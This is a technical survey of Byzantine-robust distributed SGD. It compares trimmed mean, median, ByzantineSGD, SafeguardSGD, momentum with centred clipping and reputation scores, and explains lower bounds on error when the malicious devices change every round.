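| 0 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 78.3 | 51.9 | 25.7 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 48.5 | 75.8 | 54.6 |
| 7 | 77.9 | 43.4 | 74.0 | 43.7 |

Random guessing would achieve 10 percent accuracy. With four attackers and similar data across devices, assuming one attacker too few lowered accuracy by about 50 percentage points, while assuming three too many lowered it by less than two. When the devices had very different data, overestimating the number of attackers also lowered accuracy by about 11 points. Random noise is a crude attack, so these results probably overstate how well the trimmed mean works, but the loss from setting q too low should not depend much on the details of the attack.

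The columns without attackers show that q = 7 lowered accuracy by about two points with similar data and by 22 points with very different data. *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) proves more generally that the worst-case error without Byzantine devices increases with the number of such devices a rule can tolerate, and that training slows in a similar way.

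The coordinate-wise median does not require a guess for q, but it always loses as much accuracy as the trimmed mean does with maximum trimming. With 16 devices and q = 7, the trimmed mean keeps only the two middle values in each entry, and their average is the median. The last row of the table therefore also gives the accuracy of the coordinate-wise median.

If the operator can roughly estimate b, the trimmed mean with q set somewhat above that estimate seems the better choice, especially when the devices hold similar data. If the devices hold very different data and attacks are unlikely, any robust rule may do more harm than good.

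When the number of Byzantine devices varies between rounds, q must be set for the worst round, not the average one. If each of 100 devices becomes Byzantine independently with probability 0.1, even q = 20 is too low in about eight rounds out of 10,000. Under the trimmed mean, attackers can ruin the model in one such round if the server accepts messages of any magnitude. The median remains robust as long as most devices are honest, so an operator who cannot rule out such rounds may prefer it despite its drawbacks.

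## Collecting evidence against devices when identities persist

When the same devices stay Byzantine, a server can identify them from the gradients they send across rounds. Suppose ten devices hold the same data and the noise in each honest gradient has a standard deviation of 1. Two of the devices are Byzantine in every round and add 0.5 to the gradients they send. One round is not enough to identify them, because noise alone puts nearly a third of honest gradients more than 0.5 above the true gradient.

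If the server keeps a running sum of each device's gradients, independent noise partly cancels, so after 100 rounds the honest sums have a standard deviation of √100 = 10. The added errors accumulate and shift each Byzantine device's sum by 50, which is five standard deviations.

| Rounds | Spread of honest sums | Shift of a Byzantine sum | Shift divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
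| 25 | 5 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| 400 | 20 | 200 | 10 |

Smaller errors take longer to find but do less damage per round. An error of 0.1 per round reaches five standard deviations only after 2,500 rounds.

The server can make this comparison without knowing the true gradient. All honest devices compute gradients of the same loss at the same model, so the sums of their gradients stay close together even as the model changes. A Byzantine device's sum drifts away from those of the honest devices.

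If two randomly chosen devices are Byzantine in each round instead, each device is Byzantine in about 20 of the 100 rounds. Every sum then has the same expected shift, 20 × 0.5 = 10, so comparing the sums cannot single out any device. Some devices are Byzantine a little more often than others, but this changes their shifts by only about 2, against a noise of 10. Even if the server could identify these devices, banning them would not help, because each draw is independent of the last. The harm to the model is the same whether or not identities persist, since two false gradients out of ten bias the average by 0.1 in every round.

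### ByzantineSGD

Alistarh and colleagues built ByzantineSGD, an algorithm for convex losses, on this kind of accumulation. Each device computes one stochastic gradient per round, and every honest device's gradient lies within a known distance V of the true gradient. The server keeps the model within a distance D of its starting point, x(1).

For each device i, the server keeps two running totals:

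- Bᵢ is the sum of all the gradients gᵢ(t) that the device has sent.
- Aᵢ is the sum of the inner products ⟨gᵢ(t), x(t) − x(1)⟩, which is a single number.

The server needs Aᵢ because an attacker can do harm with errors that cancel in Bᵢ. The attacker can push the model up whenever it is above its starting point and down whenever it is below. Each error drives the model further from its starting point, and the errors accumulate in Aᵢ. In the proof, the damage from an error depends on its inner product with x(t) − x\*, where x\* is the best model. The server does not know x\*, but this vector is the sum of x(t) − x(1), which Aᵢ covers, and the constant x(1) − x\*, for which Bᵢ is enough.

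In each round the server compares every device with a median. For the numbers Aᵢ this is the ordinary median. For the vectors Bᵢ, the server takes the total of any device that has more than half of all devices within a set distance of it. It picks a median for the current round's gradients in the same way. A device stays in use only if it meets three conditions:

- |Aᵢ − A_med| ≤ 4DV√(TC)
- ‖Bᵢ − B_med‖ ≤ 4V√(TC)
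- ‖gᵢ(t) − g_med‖ ≤ 4V

Here T is the total number of rounds and C = log(16nT/p), where p is the accepted probability of failure. A device that fails a test is permanently excluded, and training continues with the others without a restart.

Honest devices pass because their errors have mean zero regardless of what happened earlier. By a standard inequality, every honest Bᵢ is therefore within 2V√(tC) of the sum of the true gradients after t rounds, with high probability. Any two honest totals are then at most 4V√(tC) apart, and since most devices are honest, every honest device qualifies as the median device.

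The condition on Bᵢ appears to be too strict by a factor of two. A Byzantine device can also qualify as the median if enough honest totals lie on its side of the group. An honest total on the far side could then be up to 8V√(tC) away, so the proof does not rule out a false ban. Doubling the tolerance fixes the proof and changes the convergence rate only by a constant.

The tolerances are wide. With 100 devices, 10,000 rounds and p = 0.01, the limit on Bᵢ is about 1,840V, so a device with a constant error of 0.5V would exceed it only after about 3,700 rounds.

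Byzantine devices that stay within the limits can remain in use to the end. Their total error is then at most proportional to √T, so their average error per round shrinks as the run gets longer. With a well-chosen learning rate, the loss at the average of the models exceeds the minimum by at most the order of

LD²/T + DV√C/√(nT) + αDV√C/√T

where L limits how quickly the gradient can change. Apart from the logarithm C, the first two terms are the usual ones for SGD without attackers. The attackers add only the third. All three terms go to zero as T grows, so there is no error floor.

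The server needs on the order of 1/ε + 1/(nε²) + α²/ε² rounds, up to logarithmic factors, to bring the excess loss down to ε. For small ε, the last two terms dominate. With 100 devices, tolerating ten Byzantine ones roughly doubles the number of rounds, and tolerating twenty multiplies it by five. Alistarh and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the α²/ε² term. Adding devices therefore stops helping much once n exceeds 1/α², which is 25 devices when α = 0.2.

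The server could instead reduce the noise within each round by having each device average a large batch of gradients, then taking the median of those averages. Alistarh and colleagues estimate that each device would need to compute about 1/ε² gradients per round for at least 1/ε rounds. At ε = 0.01, that is at least a million gradients per device, compared with roughly ten thousand or fewer for ByzantineSGD, ignoring constants and logarithms.

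ByzantineSGD works poorly on neural networks, whose losses are not convex. When Allen-Zhu and colleagues tried it on one, a simple attack made training diverge or settle on very poor models, or led the server to remove most of the honest devices. The method is vulnerable because its tolerance is set for the whole run. A device can behave honestly for most of the run and then use up the entire tolerance in a short burst, from which a neural network may not recover.

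### SafeguardSGD

SafeguardSGD is the same group's method for non-convex losses, and it measures each device over limited windows of rounds. One step at a time, it works like this:

1. All n devices start on a list of trusted devices.
2. In each round, the server divides every trusted device's gradient by the number of trusted devices and adds the result to two totals for that device. The total Aᵢ restarts every W₁ rounds, and Bᵢ restarts every W₀ rounds, where W₀ is the shorter window.
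3. The server looks for a median device, which is any trusted device whose Aᵢ has more than n/2 of the trusted devices' totals within a distance θ₁. It finds another for the short window, using Bᵢ and a distance θ₀.
4. A device remains trusted in the next round only if its Aᵢ is within 2θ₁ of the median device's total and its Bᵢ is within 2θ₀.
5. The server averages the current gradients of all devices that were trusted at the start of the round, adds a little random noise and takes a step.

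The thresholds θ₀ and θ₁ grow as the square roots of W₀ and W₁, up to logarithmic factors, because the honest devices' totals spread at that rate. The factor of two in step 4 corrects ByzantineSGD by allowing for a median device that is itself Byzantine.

A longer window reduces the average error that attackers can add per round. In the opening example, suppose the server tolerates a shift of three standard deviations. Attackers can then add a total error of 30 over 100 rounds, or 0.3 per round, but only 0.03 per round over 10,000 rounds, for a total of 300.

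The proof needs two windows because its two arguments run over different numbers of rounds. The short window is used to show that the loss keeps falling while the gradient is large, and the long one that the model escapes saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. If the only goal is a small gradient, one window is enough, and the server needs on the order of (α² + 1/n)/ε⁴ rounds to reach gradients of length ε. Escaping saddle points as well multiplies this bound by the number of parameters.

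Because of the order of steps 4 and 5, a device that fails the test still contributes to the current update, so each attacker can deliver one false gradient of any size. Karimireddy and colleagues had four of ten devices send enormous random vectors, in round 1 of one run and in round 2,000 of another. The server removed the attackers afterwards, but the model never recovered. The proof excludes this case by assuming that false gradients stay within V of the true one. The justification is that a server can easily catch larger errors with another check, but that check has to run before the update.

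### How SafeguardSGD did against six attacks

Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-20, an image recognition network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Four of the ten devices were Byzantine. Ordinary SGD using only the six honest devices' gradients reached 91.7 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 68.0 percent on CIFAR-100, which serve as the ideal values. The long window lasted six passes over the data, and the short window lasted one.

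In the variance attack, which Baruch and colleagues introduced in 2019, Byzantine devices collude to shift the mean by a fraction of the honest gradients' standard deviation, here 0.3. Sign flipping reverses the gradient, label flipping poisons the labels, and in the delayed attack a device sends a gradient from 1,000 rounds earlier. In the other two attacks, which target SafeguardSGD itself, devices send the reversed gradient multiplied by 0.6, which stays just within the thresholds, or by 0.7, which sometimes exceeds them.

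The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. Krum was tested with only three attackers because four out of ten exceeds its limit. Zeno is a memoryless method that scores each gradient by how much it would lower the loss on a small sample at the server.

| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median | Krum | Zeno | Attackers that SafeguardSGD caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
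| Variance | 91.8 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 22.4 | 33.4 | All four |
| Sign flipping | 92.1 | 22.0 | 59.7 | 70.9 | 22.4 | All four |
| Label flipping | 92.4 | 31.9 | 83.1 | 83.5 | 91.7 | None |
| Delayed gradients | 91.4 | 29.4 | 74.4 | 79.3 | 77.3 | None |
| Reversed, × 0.6 | 89.3 | 21.4 | 23.1 | 28.7 | 74.5 | None |
| Reversed, × 0.7 | 92.1 | 21.6 | 20.0 | 24.5 | 33.4 | One, two and four in three runs |

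The variance attack behaved much like the opening example. By round 100, the totals of any two honest devices were between 5.3 and 6.3 apart, while every Byzantine total was at least 12.5 away from every honest one. In these experiments the server automatically set its threshold to 1.5 times the radius around the median device that contained a majority of devices. Here that gives a threshold between 8 and 9.5, which easily separates the two groups. The server had caught all four attackers by round 150.

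The test caught none of the devices that flipped labels or sent old gradients, and keeping them did not reduce accuracy. Their messages differed from honest ones but still helped train the model. In this respect the test works as intended, since a server only needs to remove devices that do damage.

The attack with the factor 0.6 is more worrying because the server caught none of the attacking devices, and accuracy fell by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and by eight points, to 60.0 percent, on CIFAR-100. An attacker that knows the thresholds can evidently do some lasting harm by staying just inside them. The memoryless methods did far worse, reaching at most about 5 percent on CIFAR-100.

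The table probably overstates SafeguardSGD's advantage somewhat. Krum and this version of the geometric median each output a single device's gradient, so they lose the benefit of averaging even without an attack. Against sign flipping, the plain average of all ten gradients reached 81.4 percent, better than any memoryless rule in the table. The results for the variance attack are harder to attribute to this loss of averaging, and they held in a larger test with 24 Byzantine devices out of 50.

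Allen-Zhu and colleagues also wanted the method to cope with transient failures, such as a device that sends bad gradients for ten passes over the data and then works correctly again. They had the server restore all devices to the trusted list every six passes, and a graph shows that training still went well under the variance attack. One pass took 500 rounds, so if the server needed at most 150 rounds to catch the attackers after each reset, they were active in no more than 5 percent of rounds. The test is only indirect evidence about transient failures, because they describe resets but no device that recovered.

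### Device momentum and centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues use history without keeping a list of suspects. Each device maintains a running average of its own gradients, called its momentum, and sends this to the server in place of the latest gradient:

mᵢ(t) = ρ·mᵢ(t−1) + (1 − ρ)·gᵢ(t)

The number ρ sets how many past gradients the momentum effectively averages, which is roughly 100 at ρ = 0.99. In the opening example, this reduces the standard deviation of honest messages from 1 to about 0.07, while a constant error of 0.5 stays at 0.5. The error is now about seven standard deviations, large enough to detect in a single round. An attacker can still send any momentum, but it has to stay within a much narrower range to remain hidden.

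The server can combine the momenta with any sufficiently robust aggregation rule. Karimireddy and colleagues propose centred clipping, which starts from the previous round's result, v, and limits how far each message can pull it:

new v = v + (1/n) · Σᵢ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖)

If a message is further than τ from v, the server shortens the difference to length τ. Suppose v is 1, τ is 2, nine honest devices send 1.1, and one Byzantine device sends −109. The honest differences of 0.1 are unchanged, and the difference of −110 becomes −2. The new v is 1 + (0.9 − 2)/10 = 0.89, whereas the plain average would be −9.91. The Byzantine devices together can shift v by at most ατ in one step, however large their messages are.

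This is a softer use of history than SafeguardSGD's. The server removes no devices, an honest device that sends an unusual message still has some influence, and old gradients fade from the average. The server does not need to keep records because each device stores its own history.

With suitable settings, the average squared length of the gradient over T rounds is at most on the order of

√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + α) )

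This bound also goes to zero as T grows. Karimireddy and colleagues prove separately that methods without history cannot achieve this. In the theory, the memory must get longer and the learning rate smaller as T increases, because momentum built from old gradients is only useful if the model has not moved far since they were computed. If each device also computes its current gradient at the previous model and uses it to correct the momentum, the bound falls as T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2).

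For 100 devices and α = 0.1, the factor 1/n + α is 0.11. SafeguardSGD's corresponding factor, 1/n + α², is 0.02, so its bound gives about a fifth as many rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. But it relies on the stronger assumption that honest noise never exceeds a fixed limit. Karimireddy and colleagues assume only that the noise has bounded variance, which also allows normally distributed noise. Their guarantee for centred clipping covers Byzantine fractions up to 0.1 and has a constant of 4,000, which they did not try to improve.

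They tested the method by training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 devices. The attacks included the variance attack and another that also spreads small errors over many rounds. Momentum generally improved every aggregation rule they tried, and centred clipping was the best rule in almost all cases. Against these two attacks, it performed almost as well as training without attackers. The paper presents these results only as graphs and is inconsistent about the number of Byzantine devices, which is five for most attacks and eleven for one in the main text, but eleven throughout in the appendix.

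Centred clipping also worked on the imbalanced version of MNIST, where the median-based rules had failed. Accuracy changed little when Karimireddy and colleagues varied τ between 0.1 and 1,000, so the method does not seem to need careful tuning. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) later presented attacks that get past centred clipping.

### Reputation scores and predictions

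The methods described so far judge devices by comparing them with each other, so they need an honest majority. A server that has some clean data of its own can judge devices against that data instead. *ByGARS* (Regatti, Chen and Gupta, 2020) uses such data to give each device a reputation score, then weights the devices' gradients by these scores when combining them.

In the faster of their two algorithms, ByGARS++, the server computes its own gradient h on a small sample of clean data. It then updates the score qᵢ of each device:

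qᵢ ← (1 − a)·qᵢ + a·⟨gᵢ, h⟩

The inner product is positive if the device's gradient points roughly the same way as the server's, and negative if it points the opposite way. A single comparison is very noisy. Zeno did poorly against sign flipping in the SafeguardSGD experiments because it scored each gradient without using earlier rounds, from only ten samples. ByGARS++ averages the comparisons over many rounds, with a parameter *a* that determines how fast old ones lose weight in the average.

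Scores can be negative, which makes some attackers useful. If a device always reverses its gradient, its score becomes negative, and multiplying the gradient by that score restores the right direction. In a test with eight devices that all flipped signs, training went about as well as with no attack, which no method that relies on a majority could achieve.

The variance attack was harder to handle. With four attackers among the eight devices, ByGARS++ failed on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The slower algorithm, ByGARS, did better, though it still lost some accuracy. It tries each step on the clean data and adjusts the scores before updating the model.

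This method requires extra trust in the clean data. Regatti and colleagues set aside 250 training examples at the server and assume they come from the same distribution as the devices' data. They suggest an operator could get such data from public datasets, earlier leaks or volunteers. Volunteered data would need checking, since a volunteer may be an attacker.

The convergence proof also assumes that each attacker multiplies its gradients by random factors from a distribution that never changes. This excludes an attacker that builds up a good reputation before attacking. With a = 0.01 and gradients of steady length, a device that suddenly starts to reverse its gradients would keep a positive score for about 69 rounds, during which the server would add the reversed gradients to the update as if they were honest.

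The scores are useless for a different reason when the attacking devices are random in each round. If every device flips its sign in a random fifth of the rounds, all devices have the same expected score, and the weighted sum is a rescaled plain average.

FLDetector, which Zhang, Cao, Jia and Gong published in 2022, compares each device with its own past and needs no clean data. The server predicts a device's next update from its previous one and from how the model has changed since. It suspects devices whose updates repeatedly differ from the prediction. This partly accounts for devices whose data differ from everyone else's, but the prediction is meaningful only if the previous message came from the same device in the same condition.

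### The risk of banning an honest device

A higher threshold makes false bans less likely but delays detection. Suppose that 80 honest devices have normally distributed sums and the server bans any device whose sum is more than three standard deviations from the true total. At a single check after 100 rounds, the server would catch a device with an error of 0.5 per round about 98 percent of the time. But it would also have a one-in-five chance of banning at least one honest device, and that chance would rise with every further check. With a threshold of five standard deviations, the chance of a false ban at one check would be about 1 in 20,000, but the server would catch the attacker only half of the time after 100 rounds and would need about 250 rounds to be nearly certain of catching it.

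The thresholds in ByzantineSGD and SafeguardSGD include logarithms to account for this repeated testing. If the noise is bounded and all devices draw from the same data, it is very likely that no honest device ever fails a test.

Differences between devices' data are a more serious problem than noise because the gap they cause between gradients never averages out. An honest device whose gradient is off by 2 in every round has a sum that is off by 200 after 100 rounds, four times the shift of the attacker in the opening example. Waiting longer only makes the evidence against this device look stronger. The proofs for ByzantineSGD, SafeguardSGD and momentum with centred clipping exclude such cases. Özfatura and colleagues warn that in federated learning, where data usually differ between devices, a server may mistake honest devices for attackers and discard them.

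The harm from a false ban also depends on how the data is distributed across devices. In a data centre where all machines draw from the same dataset, banning one honest machine out of a hundred loses about one percent of the computing power. In federated learning, the banned device may be one of the few with a certain kind of data, and the model would then do worse for the people that device represents.

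False bans also shrink the honest majority. SafeguardSGD's median device must be close to more than half of the original n devices, however many the server has removed. With six honest and four Byzantine devices, one false ban leaves five honest devices, one fewer than required. The server could then find a median device only if a Byzantine device were close enough to complete the majority.

Karimireddy and colleagues call permanent removal "a decision of high risk" and object that periodic resets depend too much on the choice of window. Resets do limit the damage from removing an honest device by mistake. In the SafeguardSGD experiments, such a device would have been excluded for at most six passes over the data instead of the rest of the 140. But resets also readmit attackers, who stay until the server has collected enough evidence against them again.

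Removal with regular resets seems reasonable when one operator supplies all the data and can estimate the noise well. If devices hold their own data, a drifting sum is weak evidence for a ban, and limiting a device's influence is safer than excluding it. A permanent ban needs stronger evidence, such as a wrong answer to a task that several other devices also completed.

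## What is lost when identities are reshuffled every round

In the earlier example, two of ten devices add 0.5 to gradients whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the pair changes at random every round, no device builds up a suspicious record, but the attack still shifts the average by 0.1 in the same direction each time.

With the loss ½(x − 4)², the average update is zero where (x − 4) + 0.1 = 0, so the model settles around 3.9 instead of 4. Noise from the honest devices also makes the model jitter, by about 0.07 at a learning rate of 0.1. A learning rate of 0.01 reduces the jitter to about 0.02, but the model still hovers around 3.9. More rounds and smaller steps remove the effect of noise but not the bias. Using the median doesn't help, because with many devices in these proportions it also shifts by almost exactly 0.1.

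A flatter loss makes the same bias more harmful. If the loss is (0.01/2)(x − 4)², the gradient is 0.01(x − 4), and a bias of 0.1 moves the resting point by 10. On a completely flat stretch there is no resting point, and after 100 rounds at a learning rate of 0.1, the bias has moved the model by 1, while the noise has typically moved it by about 0.3.

Dorfman and colleagues put the largest bias that attackers can hide at the order of σ√α per round. Attackers reach this by imitating noise that is usually absent and occasionally large. If a fraction α of messages differ from the rest by σ/√α, they shift the mean by σ√α, yet honest gradients with variance at most σ² could show the same pattern.

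### Algorithms that ignore who sent what

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that such a bias defeats all algorithms that they call permutation-invariant. The output of these algorithms stays the same when the devices are relabelled, even if the relabelling differs from round to round.

For example, suppose devices A, B and C send 1, 1 and 9 in one round and the same values in the next. A server that keeps records for each device would start to flag C. If the devices instead sent 1, 9 and 1 in the second round, no single device would stand out. A permutation-invariant algorithm has to produce the same model in both cases.

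Memoryless rules such as the median and Krum are permutation-invariant because, within one round, a device's number is only a name. The number becomes informative when the server links messages from different rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues state that every memoryless method is permutation-invariant, which is slightly too strong. A memoryless rule could give device 3 double weight, or always average devices 1 and 2 together first, and relabelling the devices would then change the output. Such exceptions matter little here because arbitrary weights and groups don't help identify which devices are Byzantine.

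Some algorithms with memory are permutation-invariant too. For example, a server can take the median of the gradients in each round and average these medians over time, without tracking which device sent which gradient. The averaging reduces the noise in the medians but not their bias. Momentum computed on each device is not permutation-invariant, because it combines gradients from the same device across rounds.

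Karimireddy and colleagues also tested permutation-invariant algorithms on CIFAR-10 under the variance attack. All the robust rules lost a lot of accuracy, including the team's own centred clipping without momentum.

### The lower bound

The theorem concerns strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere by at least some amount μ. The loss ½(x − 4)² has μ = 1. For any permutation-invariant algorithm, there is a μ-strongly convex problem on which the model after t rounds has an expected excess loss of at least

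c · ασ²/μ, provided that αn ≥ 4(1 + log t)

where c is a fixed constant and the logarithm is natural. With α = 0.2 and t = 1,000, the right-hand side of the condition is 31.6, so the theorem needs about 160 devices.

The proof constructs two training problems that produce the same messages but have different solutions. In Problem 1, every device is honest, but a gradient is occasionally very different from the usual one. In Problem 2, the honest gradients have no noise, and Byzantine devices send the unusual messages. The table shows this construction for 160 devices with α = 0.2, σ = 1 and μ = 1.

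| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantine devices per round | None | 32 |
| Honest gradient at model x | x, or x − 5.48 with probability 1/30 | Always x |
| Source of the messages x − 5.48 | Honest devices, by chance | Byzantine devices |
| Average number of such messages per round | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Best model | 0.18 | 0 |

In general, the unusual gradient has probability α/6 and differs from the usual one by σ√(6/α). This keeps the variance below σ² and moves the best model to σ√(α/6)/μ.

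In each round of Problem 2, the attackers draw the number of unusual messages from the distribution that Problem 1 would produce. They can do so as long as that number does not exceed αn, which is 32 here. The theorem's condition ensures that, with probability at least one half, the number stays within this limit for all t rounds. (The printed proof reverses an inequality at this step, but the argument works once this is corrected.) When it does, the server receives the same unlabelled messages in both problems and has to give the same answer, which cannot be close to both 0 and 0.18.

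The guaranteed error, with constants included, is ασ²/(96μ), or about 0.002 in this example. It is tiny, but it does not shrink as the number of devices grows, and it increases without limit as μ approaches zero.

The requirement of 160 devices is also very conservative. With 20 devices, four of them Byzantine, the number of unusual messages stays at or below four in all 1,000 rounds with probability about 0.66, so the argument already works. For any fixed number of devices, the condition fails in a long enough run, because Problem 1 eventually produces a round with too many unusual messages. But 300 devices are enough for more than a million rounds.

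### Why random identities extend the bound to every algorithm

If identities are fixed, a server that keeps records can tell the two problems apart. After 100 rounds, only about five of the 160 devices would never have sent an unusual message in Problem 1, compared with at least 128 in Problem 2.

Karimireddy and colleagues remark that this difference disappears if the Byzantine devices can change in every round. The bound then applies to all algorithms, and they conclude that convergence is impossible. They don't prove this separately, but the missing step is short when identities are random.

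Suppose that c devices send unusual messages in some round. In Problem 1, every device is equally likely to send one, independently of the others and of earlier rounds, so every set of c devices is equally likely to be responsible. In Problem 2, αn Byzantine devices are drawn at random each round, and c of them, also drawn at random, send the unusual messages. Every set of c devices is again equally likely, regardless of earlier rounds. The complete record, including who sent each message, therefore has the same distribution in both problems, so SafeguardSGD, device momentum and reputation scores can do no better than the median at telling the problems apart.

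An attacker who chooses identities can choose them at random, so the bound covers chosen identities as well.

An example with three devices, one of them Byzantine in each round, shows that the floor does not depend on having many devices. Each honest device draws a data value z, which is 0 or 1, and sends x − z. The right model is the share of ones in the data, which is 0.2 in case A and 0.6 in case B.

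In case B, the Byzantine device always acts as if it had drawn a 0. In case A, it reads the two honest messages before sending its own. If neither reports a 1, it reports a 1 with probability 3/4. If exactly one does, it always reports a 1. If both do, it reports a 0. The probabilities are as follows.

| Number of ones | Honest messages, case A | Honest messages, case B | All three messages, either case |
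|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The last column is identical for both cases, no matter how many rounds are run. If the Byzantine device is chosen at random each round, device names add no information, because any device is equally likely to have sent a given message. A server therefore cannot determine from any amount of this data whether the answer is 0.2 or 0.6, even though two of the three devices are honest in every round.

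### An error floor is not a collapse

The lower bound implies that some error remains, but not that it is large, and a memoryless rule can keep the error to the same order as the bound. If the attacker chooses its devices before the samples are drawn, the average honest message is unbiased. A robust rule's output then has a squared bias of at most κσ², where κ is the rule's constant for the average squared deviation of honest messages. Dorfman and colleagues' analysis of biased gradients implies that, with a small enough learning rate, the average squared gradient falls to about that level. For a strongly convex loss, the excess loss is then at most κσ²/(2μ).

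The constant that Allouah and colleagues proved for the trimmed mean is 2.67 at α = 0.2, which gives an upper bound of 1.3σ²/μ. The floor for the best possible algorithm therefore lies between 0.002 and 1.3 times σ²/μ. Both ends of this wide range are proportional to σ²/μ and, for small α, also to α. The upper bound does not require the same devices to be honest from round to round.

Neural networks are not strongly convex, so neither figure applies to them directly. The variance attack in the SafeguardSGD experiments showed that a bias hidden in the noise can ruin training in practice. The same devices attacked in every round of those experiments, but a memoryless rule would have been just as vulnerable if the attackers had changed.

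The bound also relies on an unfavourable kind of noise, in which rare gradients are far from the rest. If every honest gradient is within V of the true one, Dorfman and colleagues show that averaging only the messages near a median message gives a squared error of order V²(α² + 1/n), up to logarithms. When V is not much larger than σ, this error is smaller than ασ² for small α and large n. In the two-problem proof, V is about σ√(6/α), so α²V² is about 6ασ² and the advantage disappears. The example with three devices has bounded noise and still has a floor, so bounding the noise can lower the floor without removing it.

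### Using all of the local data

Both constructions work only if honest gradients are noisy. If σ is zero and the devices hold the same data, all honest messages are identical, and the server can recover the correct gradient by majority vote in every round if most devices are honest.

Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who may choose a new set of devices in each round. In their method, each device computes its gradient on all of its local data. The server divides the devices into k groups, averages the gradients within each group, and takes the geometric median of the k averages. A Byzantine device can corrupt only its own group's average. With at most q Byzantine devices per round and k somewhat larger than 2q, most groups contain no Byzantine device in any round, whichever devices the attacker picks.

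Let N be the total number of data samples and d the number of parameters. After on the order of log N rounds, the distance from the best model is of order

max(√(dq/N), √(d/N))

Even without attackers, no method can generally achieve an error below √(d/N), because a finite sample never describes the population perfectly. Tolerating q attackers therefore increases the error by at most a factor of √q. With a million samples, 100 parameters and q = 20, the error bounds are about 0.045 with attackers and 0.01 without, ignoring constants.

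This is consistent with the lower bound, because further rounds do not reduce the error √(dq/N), and only more data does. The error is also about the size the lower bound would suggest. A device with N/n samples has a gradient variance of about σ²n/N. Multiplying by α = q/n gives σ²q/N. Since σ² is typically proportional to d, the squared error is proportional to dq/N, as Chen and colleagues found.

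Because the devices use the same data in every round, attackers could steer the model towards places where those data happen to be misleading. Fresh samples in each round would avoid this problem. Chen and colleagues instead rule it out by proving that the group averages are close to the true gradient at all possible models simultaneously.

That step requires each group to hold more samples than the model has parameters, by at least a logarithmic factor. The loss over the whole population must also be strongly convex. Linear regression can meet these conditions, but a large neural network usually has far too many parameters. Going through all the local data in every round would also take a lot of computation.

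### The price of larger batches

A device can also reduce its noise without using all of its data, by using batches of b samples. This lowers the floor from order ασ²/μ to order ασ²/(bμ), so b has to grow like 1/ε to keep the floor proportional to a target ε.

Dorfman and colleagues estimate that a device would need batches of order T over T rounds, and therefore T² gradients in total. The estimate follows from their bound for convex losses. If the model stays within a region of diameter D, the excess loss is at most

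D²/(2Tγ) + γv² + D·(bias)

where γ is the learning rate and v² the variance of the update. Choosing γ of order 1/√T makes the first two terms of order 1/√T. The bias has to fall to the same order to keep up. Since a batch of b leaves a bias of order σ√(α/b), b must be of order T. For 10,000 rounds, that means 100 million gradients per device instead of 10,000.

This overstates the computation needed, because large batches also reduce v², which lets the server take bigger steps and stop much earlier. Ignoring constants, an accuracy of 0.01 would take about 100 rounds with batches of 10,000, or a million gradients per device, which agrees with the estimate by Alistarh and colleagues. In the bound for non-convex losses, the bias is squared, so batches of order √T seem to be enough to match the usual rate. Over 10,000 rounds, that would also come to a million gradients.

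Random batch sizes reduce the computation further. Dorfman and colleagues' method uses only a few gradients per device in most rounds and thousands in rare rounds. The server gives extra weight to the change that the larger batch makes to the aggregated gradient. On average, the update then has as little bias as one from a batch of order T, but each device computes only about 20 gradients per round in expectation when T is 10,000. Their convergence proof holds even if identities change every round, and its error bound goes to zero as T grows.

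The claim that convergence is impossible with changing identities is too broad. It holds when each device computes a fixed number of gradients per round. But if a device can compute many gradients at the same model before identities change, it can average out its own noise, and the server needs no record from earlier rounds.

The method requires each honest device to stay honest until the round ends. In 10,000 rounds, about one is expected to use 8,192 gradients per device. If machines fail or attackers move at a steady hourly rate, identities are most likely to change during that long round. The method then needs the additional protection that Dorfman and colleagues designed for limited switching.

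### Heterogeneity leaves a floor of its own

Larger batches don't reduce the effect of differences between the devices' data. In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) separate the two effects by dividing the final error into a part that disappears with more gradient computations and a part that never does, which they call the Byzantine error.

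They measure heterogeneity by ζ², the largest possible average squared gap between the honest devices' true gradients and the mean of those gradients. For an aggregation rule with constant κ, they prove that the length of the final gradient can be as large as order

√κ · ζ

whatever the number of rounds. The gradient noise does not appear in this expression. In the earlier example with gradients of 3 and −1, ζ is 2, and the best possible constant at α = 0.2 gives √0.33 · 2, or about 1.2, up to a fixed factor.

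The proof again uses two problems with different solutions and an aggregation rule that meets the usual guarantee but gives the same output on both. The result therefore limits what can be proved from that guarantee alone, and a particular rule may do better. The paper contrasts this with an earlier bound of order √α · ζ, which applies even to the best rule that ignores identities.

Noise does increase the amount of computation. For non-convex losses, bringing the vanishing part of the error down to ε takes at least on the order of

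(κ + 1/((1 − α)n)) · σ²/ε⁴ + 1/ε²

gradient computations per device, leaving out the factors for the shape of the loss. Extra devices reduce only the term with n in it. Shi and colleagues construct a method that matches this bound up to logarithms. For strongly convex losses, their upper bounds still contain additional factors of L/μ, the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature.

These results assume that each device's identity is fixed. Shi and colleagues define one honest set and one Byzantine set for all rounds, and aim to minimize average loss over the honest set. Each device can therefore combine gradients from many rounds, which helps explain why noise slows their methods' convergence but does not leave an error that further training cannot remove.

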